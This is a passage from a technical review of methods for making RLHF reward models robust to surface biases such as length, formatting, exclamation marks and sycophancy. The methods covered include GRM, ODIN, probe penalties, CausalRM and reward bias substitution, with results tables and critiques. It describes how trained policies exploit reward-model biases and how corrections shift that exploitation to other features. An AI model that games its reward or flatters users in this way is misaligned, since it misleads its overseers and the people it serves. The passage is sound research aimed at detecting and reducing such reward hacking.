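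- DPO: −log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))
- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β log(π(A)/π(B)))
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): −log σ(β log π(A))

The second form saves memory because it doesn't need π₀. The third is the simplest, since it only makes chosen replies more probable.

These losses come from an adversarial argument. Imagine an opponent who writes replies to get the highest possible reward, while paying a penalty for straying from the starting model. A reward model that gives high scores to strange text is easy to exploit, so one can train it to minimise

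L_reward + γ · (the opponent's best result)

where γ sets how much the opponent matters. The opponent's best strategy π* is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), the same solution that leads to DPO. The reward can therefore be rewritten in terms of π*. Doing this in part of L_reward produces the DPO loss. Doing it in the opponent's term produces an SFT loss, provided the scores are shifted so that chosen replies average zero.

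In the derivation, the reward fully determines π*, but Yang and colleagues then replace π* with a separate language head in GRM, which the derivation doesn't justify. Making chosen replies more probable under that head no longer directly limits the reward for strange text, because it affects the reward only through the shared hidden states. The derivation therefore suggests which losses to try but doesn't guarantee a more robust reward model.

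GRM also lets the hidden states change as long as the language head still predicts text well from them, which is a much looser constraint than freezing them at their pretrained values.

### Results on new data

Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B reward models on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from that collection and on two out-of-distribution tests, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and human judgements from MT-Bench.

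| Reward model | Pairs | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM, DPO | 400,000 | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| GRM, SFT | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Frozen layers | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary training | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
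| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| GRM, DPO | 40,000 | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| GRM, SFT | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With SFT regularisation and 400,000 pairs, GRM gained 1.1 points on the original source and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000 pairs, the gains were 2.7 and 8.4 points. The choice of L_reg made little difference with the larger dataset, but SFT was clearly better with the smaller one.

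Frozen layers did worse than both ordinary training and GRM in every column, so the pretrained features alone were not sufficient. With only 8,000 pairs, however, frozen layers beat ordinary training on HHH-Alignment (68.8% to 65.1%), as expected if ordinary training distorts the pretrained features. GRM scored 71.9%.

The regularisation term may do more than preserve features, because it also gives the model extra training on the chosen replies in the preference data. To help separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues ran a control in which L_reg used ordinary pretraining text instead. With 400,000 pairs, this version scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, achieving nearly all of GRM's gain. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5%, achieving half of the gain. Preservation could therefore explain most of the improvement when data are plentiful, but with less data, much of the improvement seems to come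 from training on the chosen replies.

GRM also held up better than an ordinary reward model under optimisation. Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 20,000 pairs, trained new reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on those labels, and used each one to pick the best of up to 405 replies. For the 7-billion-parameter models, GRM's picks raised the gold score by about 1.5 and the ordinary reward model's picks by about 0.5. They also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, with no penalty for diverging from the starting model. GPT-4o preferred the GRM-trained model's replies in 68% of comparisons and the other model's in 27% for one reward model size, and in 73% and 21% for another. The gold score measures agreement with another reward model, so if both models scored long replies highly, picking them would count as success. GPT-4o's judgements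 are more independent, but they cover only 100 prompts.

### Transfer and reliance on features

Yang and colleagues suggest that GRM helps prevent a reward model from overfitting to spurious features. In their experiments, GRM transferred better to new data, but they did not probe or edit any named feature. The claim that GRM relies on different features is therefore an inference from the transfer result.

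Transfer can improve while reliance stays the same. Suppose a reward model compares two replies by

(difference in correctness) + 0.5 × (difference in length) + noise

where each difference is +1 or −1 and the correct reply is longer half the time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the model picks the correct reply in about 69% of pairs. Reducing the noise to 1 raises this to 81%, although the weight on length hasn't changed. The accuracy gap between pairs where the correct reply is longer and pairs where it is shorter even grows, from 17 to 24 points.

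To test directly whether a model relies on a feature, researchers can break its link with another feature and measure the effect. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) did this for images in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. They joined each picture of an object to a handwritten digit, so that birds, for example, usually appeared with a 2. The object determined the label, but the digit was easier to recognise and matched the label in 95% of training examples. They then tested on objects from another dataset, with either matching or random digits.

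| Training | Matching digits | Random digits |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 91.6% | 79.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.1% | 60.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 97.9% | 84.2% |

Full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy with matching digits and the lowest with random ones, so the model must have relied heavily on the digit. Training the head first preserved the pretrained features and reduced that reliance. When the digit matched in 99% of training examples, accuracy with random digits was 36.3% after full fine-tuning and 78.1% when the head was trained first. Preserving features can therefore change what an image model relies on, at least when the pretrained network represents the right feature well.

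Researchers could train GRM and an ordinary reward model from the same base model on pairs in which the correct reply is usually longer, then test both on pairs in which length is unrelated to correctness. They could also fit new probes for correctness and length before and after training, but these would show only whether each feature can be decoded. To find out what the reward depends on, researchers would need to edit the hidden states along each probe's direction, or lengthen replies without changing their content, and compare the effects on the score. If GRM changes what the reward depends on as intended, its score should respond less to length and more to correctness than the ordinary model's does.

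Some of Yang and colleagues' results show little sign of such a change. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, a version of GRM with a linear head raised the average on RewardBench from 68.2% to 78.3%. Over half of this gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Reasoning accuracy varied a lot with the training method, as one alternative reached 79.7% and another 43.6%. GRM gained only 1.7 points in the Chat-Hard category, which draws partly on LLMBar and its deceptively attractive answers.

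### Surface features in a GRM-trained model

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (April 2026) measured surface biases in two finished reward models. One was a 2-billion-parameter GRM based on Gemma 2, and the other was FsfairX, a larger model based on Llama 3 and trained without GRM. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench before any correction, split by whether the better reply had more or less of each surface feature than the worse one. "Overlap" is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the prompt.

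| Feature | GRM, more | GRM, less | FsfairX, more | FsfairX, less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| Paragraphs | 92.8% | 90.7% | 93.2% | 75.6% |
| Overlap | 92.2% | 89.9% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 94.3% | 85.6% | 90.8% | 71.1% |

Length made almost no difference to GRM's accuracy, while FsfairX was 17 points less accurate when the better reply was shorter. In the same study, however, GRM was slightly more sensitive to style than FsfairX. RM-Bench has an easy version, in which the better reply has the more elaborate style, and a hard version, in which the worse one does. GRM's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the easy version to 45.7% on the hard one, and FsfairX's fell from 88.4% to 49.8%.

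The two models also picked the best and worst of five replies to each of 60,000 prompts. The reply GRM picked as best was longer than the one it picked as worst in 54.9% of cases, compared with 63.2% for FsfairX. But when the two replies had different numbers of exclamation marks, GRM's pick for best had more in 67.6% of cases, compared with 52.0% for FsfairX. So GRM responded less to length than FsfairX did, but not less to surface features in general.

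Shinoda and colleagues next found neurons whose activity correlated with the five surface features they studied, including bold text, and fixed each neuron at its median value. Fixing 1.7% of GRM's neurons lowered its preference for exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9% and raised its accuracy on the hard version of RM-Bench from 45.7% to 47.6%. So GRM's score still depended partly on these neurons, most of which were in early layers. The effect on FsfairX was small, perhaps because the tuning procedure selected far fewer of its neurons.

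None of this isolates the effect of GRM, because the models differ in size and base model, and possibly in preference data. A fairer comparison is between FsfairX and an 8-billion-parameter GRM that Yang and colleagues trained from the same base model and on the same data. The GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, and FsfairX scored 84.7%. In one set of results in *RM-Bench* (2024), GRM fell from 98.1% on the easy version to 93.3% on the hard one, and FsfairX fell from 97.8% to 93.0%, so both lost 4.8 points.

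Accuracies this high leave little room for a difference. On the whole benchmark, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports 83.5% and 48.6% for the 8-billion-parameter GRM, a fall of 35 points. Shinoda and colleagues found a 39-point fall for FsfairX, but in a separate evaluation, so the four-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. In the best-matched comparison so far, GRM improved overall accuracy without clearly reducing the influence of style.

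### When the pretrained features are poor

Preserving pretrained features can help only if those features are useful. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, November 2026) tested this with small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and data order.

The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as an identification number. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to compute the angle between two lines connecting pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning question, all four cities came from the same region, either the Americas or the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two regions. The 278 models had final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7%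 to 50%.

To limit changes during fine-tuning, Yang and Park added the penalty

λ|h₅ − h₅⁰|²

where h₅ is the hidden state after the fifth of six layers, h₅⁰ is its pretrained value, and λ sets the strength. This constrains the states themselves, unlike GRM's text-generation loss. They tried it on four seeds that had finished ordinary fine-tuning with 10 to 23% accuracy on mixed questions. Two rose to between 30 and 40%, and the other two stayed near chance.

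One of the two successes had exceeded 40% during ordinary fine-tuning and then declined, so the penalty may mainly have prevented that decline. The other is better evidence of an improvement, because its peak without the penalty was at most 30%. Yang and Park graded the seeds based on how well each seed fine-tuned, so the grades alone are not enough to establish that pretrained features explain the difference.

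Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to match a good model's layer-5 states and kept that target during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from under 10% to 28% in one and 27% in the other. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at 7%. In a separate version of the experiment, giving models the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while giving them shuffled coordinates had no effect. The hidden states therefore affect how well a model fine-tunes, although no simple measure of their geometry predicted which seeds would do well.

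Preserving the pretrained states too strongly also did harm. For two good seeds, ordinary fine-tuning ended at 25 to 27%. Tying the states to their pretrained values gave 17 to 28%, and the stronger penalty lowered both seeds' grades. Periodically updating the target to the model's current states, which slows change without preventing it, gave 31 to 35%. GRM similarly performed best at a moderate value of α.

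Yang and Park found a less consistent pattern in Pythia, a family of language models released with several random seeds per size. They taught the models which city each invented person lived in and which country each city was in. They then asked for the countries of people who had never appeared in that question during training. For a weak seed with 160 million parameters, tying the hidden states to their own pretrained values raised accuracy from 22% to 24–29%, while matching a strong seed's states at a late layer raised it to 40%. At 410 million parameters, preserving the model's own pretrained states helped one weak seed in every setting tried but lowered the other's accuracy when applied at later layers.

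Even a weak language model may have some features worth keeping, but the benefit of keeping them varies with the pretraining seed. GRM's published tests used only one pretrained version of each base model, so they cannot show how much its gains depend on the features that version learned. Training GRM and an ordinary reward model from each of Pythia's ten seeds would test this.

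## Regularising hidden states to remove a chosen feature

GRM's extra loss protects what the pretrained model has learned, without targeting any particular feature. Developers often know which feature they want a model to ignore, such as length or flattery, and can add a penalty for using it. What the model relies on afterwards depends on which other features predict the raters' choices.

### Where the weight goes

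Suppose a reward model has access to the correctness c and the length l of each reply, both scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Correct replies tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5 between c and l. Raters score each reply as c + 0.5l, so they prefer longer replies even among equally correct ones. Ordinary training recovers the weights 1 and 0.5.

If a heavy penalty forces the weight on length to zero, the weight on correctness rises from 1 to 1.25, because correctness now also stands in for length. The score then depends on correctness alone, as the developer wanted.

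Formatting is another surface feature. It has a correlation of 0.8 with length and 0.4 with correctness, and the raters don't care about it. If the model can use formatting but not length, the best fit gives formatting a weight of 0.36 and raises the weight on correctness only to 1.11, so most of the weight lost from length goes to formatting.

| Constraint | Correctness | Length | Formatting | Correlation of score with correctness |
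|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| No weight on length, formatting unreadable | 1.25 | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| No weight on length, formatting readable | 1.11 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Score uncorrelated with length | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.87 |

The last row comes from a stricter constraint, used by many methods, that requires the score to be uncorrelated with length. Correct replies are longer here, so a score that tracks correctness must correlate with length. Removing that correlation requires penalising long replies, which makes the score track correctness less closely than it did without any constraint.

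### Early penalties on length and flattery

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads that read the same hidden state, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). The sum of their scores has to predict the raters' choices. Two further losses push the heads apart:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length) and |w_Q·w_L|

The first strengthens the correlation between the length head's output and length and weakens it for the quality head, and the second pushes the two heads' directions towards a right angle. After training, developers discard the length head and use the quality head's output, r_Q, as the reward.

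On held-out pairs, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head still favoured long replies. It was right in 82.4% of pairs where the raters chose the longer reply and in 45.4% of the others. Since the raters chose the longer reply in 66% of pairs, the quality head must have scored the longer reply higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

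These results are compatible because the correlation pools replies to different prompts. Suppose replies of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 1 and 2, and replies of 300 and 400 words to another score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation across all four is zero, but the longer reply to each prompt scores higher. Reinforcement learning compares replies to the same prompt, so it would still favour longer replies.

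In the original tests, language models trained with ODIN's reward beat those trained with an ordinary reward at the same reply length. Later attempts went less well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods and describes one attempt in which the ODIN-trained model won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, although its replies were shorter than its opponent's.

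Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, left the reward model as it was and subtracted a penalty from its score:

r′ = r − λS

Here S is the output of a linear probe they trained on the reward model's hidden states to recognise sycophantic replies. They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. If the probe and the reward head read the same hidden state, the penalty amounts to replacing w with w − λp, where p is the probe's direction. Fein and colleagues' projection makes a similar change but uses the λ that exactly cancels the overlap between w and p. A λ based on spread can subtract too little or too much of p to do this.

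Papadatos and Freedman had a language model give feedback on 300 poems and used the reward to pick the best of up to 32 attempts. They measured how often the feedback was more positive than neutral feedback, and compared the rate when the user claimed to like the poem with the rate when the user claimed to dislike it. As the number of attempts grew, the gap between the rates widened with the ordinary reward and narrowed with the penalised one. They didn't measure whether the feedback improved, and equally harsh feedback for everyone would also close the gap. Penalising a probe's reading can also change the hidden states the probe reads without removing the trait.

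### Splitting the hidden state

Penalties like these require someone to name the feature in advance. CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, is meant to work without a list. An encoder turns the final hidden state h into two shorter vectors, a "causal" part z_c and a "non-causal" part z_n. The reward head reads only z_c. Training minimises

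L_pref + λ₁K_c + λ₂K_n + λ₃|h − ĥ|² − λ₄L_adv

L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. K_c and K_n penalise the information each part carries about the text. The squared term trains a decoder to rebuild h from both parts together, which prevents the encoder from discarding most of h. L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a second head trained to predict the raters' choices from z_n. The adversary is trained to minimise this loss and the encoder to maximise it, so z_n should end up with nothing that predicts those choices.

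No term in this loss distinguishes a cause of quality from a feature that merely predicts the label. If raters tend to choose long replies, length helps the adversary predict their choices, so training pushes the encoder to keep length out of z_n. Length also helps the reward head, so training pushes the encoder to put it into z_c, where the benefit outweighs the penalty K_c. The loss alone should therefore sort features by whether they predict the raters' choices, much as contrast-consistent search could find any property that satisfied its constraint.

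The measured results are better than this argument suggests. To test sycophancy, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones in the HH-RLHF training data. A model that picked the reply with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right on 80% of training pairs, which is more than reward models usually achieve on this dataset. In the test set, each reply had a 30% chance of having the phrase, regardless of which reply the raters chose.

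The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%. A model that always chose the reply with the phrase when only one had it, and was otherwise as accurate as before, would score about 62%, so the ordinary model evidently depended on the phrase. CausalRM fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits how much information the reward head receives but doesn't split it, fell from 70.8% to 66.8%. Limiting the information therefore seems to provide most of the protection, and splitting it a smaller part. It is unclear why CausalRM ignored a phrase that its loss should have rewarded it for using.

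A fixed opening phrase is also a poor model of flattery, because it uses the same words whatever the user thinks, while a sycophantic reply agrees with the user's beliefs.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the reward in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other models' averages varied much more and mostly fell as solutions got longer. The comparison is fair only if all the scores are on the same scale, since a model with a narrower range of scores would look insensitive to everything. It also pools solutions to different problems, as ODIN's correlation did, so it can't rule out a length preference between two solutions to the same problem.

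CausalRM did produce better language models. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, final answers were right 74.0% of the time on familiar benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. Training with InfoRM lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%. This drop would have been hard to predict from InfoRM's accuracy on fixed pairs, where it picked the preferred solution 66.1% of the time, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%.

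### Removal with a guarantee

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ask when there is only one way to split features into wanted and unwanted ones. They assume that hidden variables Z generate each text, and that the developer can measure a surrogate S for the unwanted feature, such as the reply's length. The spurious variables, Z_S, are those that depend on S, and the remaining variables, Z_C, are independent of it.

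A model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S provably recovers Z_C, up to a reversible relabelling. The main assumption is that S has enough influence, meaning that any event involving the spurious variables must change in probability between at least two values of S. The text must also completely determine the hidden variables.

The guarantee depends heavily on the definition of "spurious". In the example with correctness and length, correctness depends on length, so correctness counts as spurious too. If both are normally distributed, the part of correctness that is independent of length is c − 0.5l, the score in the last row of the table. The method would recover this part, as the theorem guarantees, but the resulting reward model would still mark replies down for being long.

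A second theorem uses several raters instead of a surrogate, and assumes that their scores are linear functions of different subsets of the hidden variables. The method then recovers the variables that all the raters use. These are the right ones if every rater uses every good feature and no bad feature is common to all the raters. If all the raters favoured length, the method would therefore treat length as part of quality.

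In practice, Ng and colleagues train an encoder and decoder with the loss

reconstruction + β · KL + λ · HSIC(Z_C, S)

The first two terms fit the distribution of texts. The last measures dependence, including non-linear dependence, and should be zero when Z_C contains nothing about S. A small network then learns the reward from Z_C alone. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the recovered and true versions of Z_C predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

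The text experiments tested small, old models (BERT and GPT-2) on data with planted cues. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers in training, but less often in some test sets. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives accuracy on the least favourable test set.

| Reward model | Planted phrase | Colour and size |
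|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Earlier invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Trained on Z_C | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Most of the gain on the shoe reviews came before the spurious variables were removed. A reward model trained on all of the encoder's variables, including the spurious ones, reached 55%. Removing the spurious ones added only the last five points, but it also cut a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. The researchers ran no text experiment on length, where the wanted and unwanted features would be harder to separate than with a phrase they inserted themselves.

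### Blocking a direction while an ordinary model trains

Fine-tuning an ordinary language model can also teach it an unwanted trait, for example when all the training replies happen to flatter the user. Two methods from 2025 change the hidden states during training so that learning the trait no longer reduces the loss.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues, projects the unwanted direction out of the hidden states throughout training. Changes along that direction then don't affect the output, so the model has to fit the data without using it. The developer removes the projection before using the model.

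The opposite approach is to add the feature during fine-tuning, using the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of replies that show a trait, such as flattery, and those of replies that don't. The developer adds this vector to the model's hidden states during fine-tuning, and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the model then no longer needs to shift along that direction to fit the data. Suppose flattering replies need a projection of 3 on the vector and the model's own projection is 0. If the developer adds the 3, the model can fit the replies without changing its own projection, which stays near 0 once the developer stops adding the vector.

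Adding a vector works for a trait that runs through the whole dataset, because the addition is the same for every text. It would do little to keep a reward model from learning length, because adding the same vector to the final hidden states of two competing replies raises both scores by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Ablation does remove a difference between replies, but the model can still use correlated directions. In the example, it could still put weight on formatting after length was ablated.

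### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers correct one bias in a reward and then train a language model with that reward. They call the outcome reward bias substitution if the trained model's replies change on another bias and their quality stays the same or falls.

Their analysis starts with the standard correction, which fits the reward to a list of surface features and subtracts the term for one of them:

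r′ = r − g·length

On the replies used to fit g, this correction removes the linear reliance on length and leaves the weights on the other features unchanged, so it always looks successful there. But reinforcement learning changes which replies the model writes. If the features of the starting model's replies are normally distributed with covariance Σ, and the reward gives them weights u, training with a penalty of strength β shifts their averages by Σu/β. Removing a length weight of 1 therefore changes the average of any other feature j by −Σ_j/β, where Σ_j is j's covariance with length.

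The same corrected reward can then have very different effects. The table below lists the four cases in their proof, with confidence as the second bias.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
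| 0.5 | Just above 0 | −0.5/β | Just below 0 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting model. They use the same reward, correction and test set, so any score computed on a fixed set of replies is the same for every row, even if the score uses the true quality of every reply.

The label "substitution" covers any change in a second bias, including a decrease. In the third row, for example, confidence falls after the correction, so the model exploits both biases less than before. Confidence can rise only if length and confidence are negatively related in the starting model's replies. There is some evidence for this, since models can hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain. A push towards shorter replies would then remove hedges and make the model sound more confident.

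### Overconfidence after a length penalty

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. The reward was a Skywork reward model's score minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies of the model at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
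|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the method worked.

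The experiment is stronger evidence of harm than of substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 points of that increase came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. The penalty may have damaged the model's open answers directly, with the extra confidence as a minor side effect. The researchers didn't measure refusals or test whether the reward model's tendency to score confident replies higher drove the change. The accuracy at λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

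Sycophancy could have been another substitute. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might favour endorsement. In the GRPO experiment, however, the models did not become significantly more or less likely to abandon an answer when the user objected.

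### Corrections that pass one test and fail another

They also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models, each used to pick the best of 64 replies. One was Fein and colleagues' projection. The other, from Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts that curve from the reward.

On general requests, the curve cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The average correlation within prompts, which determines the choice among the 64 replies, rose slightly in size from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the four newer reward models switched from favouring longer replies to favouring shorter ones. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer replies after the correction, and the accuracy of one model's chosen solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

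The projection reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models on general requests. In length-adjusted comparisons with the uncorrected choices, the replies chosen with the projection won 51.5 to 54.4% of the time for four models, but only 46.2% for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein had helped develop the projection, and the team ran the rival method at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model, which may have put the rival method at a disadvantage.

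Neither re-test measured other biases, so the failures could be overcorrection rather than substitution. Among 30 published works on correcting biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. Five, including these re-tests, had a setting in which the replies got worse. Twelve others reported better replies but didn't track enough other biases, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on quality.

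Tests on fixed replies can help choose between reward models, although they can't confirm that a particular correction worked. In one study of ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model picked the best of several replies, and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning.

### Proposed checks

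Lamparth and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to have removed a bias should use the corrected reward to pick the best of many replies or in a short run of reinforcement learning, then report how the replies changed in quality and, at a minimum, in length, confidence and sycophancy. Their second theorem states that the changes in quality and the other biases are enough to tell the four cases apart. This is close to true by definition, because those changes define the cases, but it does specify what to measure.

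Repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families is also advisable, since the four cases differed only in the starting model. Another check is to compare the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. If a correction halves all the scores, every ranking stays the same, but reinforcement learning behaves as if the penalty β had doubled.

If subtracting the full length term lowers quality, the developer can subtract only part of it, such as a quarter or a half. If a partial subtraction improves quality, the full one went too far. If no amount helps, the term probably contained useful information about quality, as it would when good answers need to be longer.

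A correction that passes all these checks could still have shifted reliance to an unmeasured feature. The claim is therefore better limited to "no substitution within the measured panel", meaning the listed features. In the example, a panel of length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed a shift to formatting.
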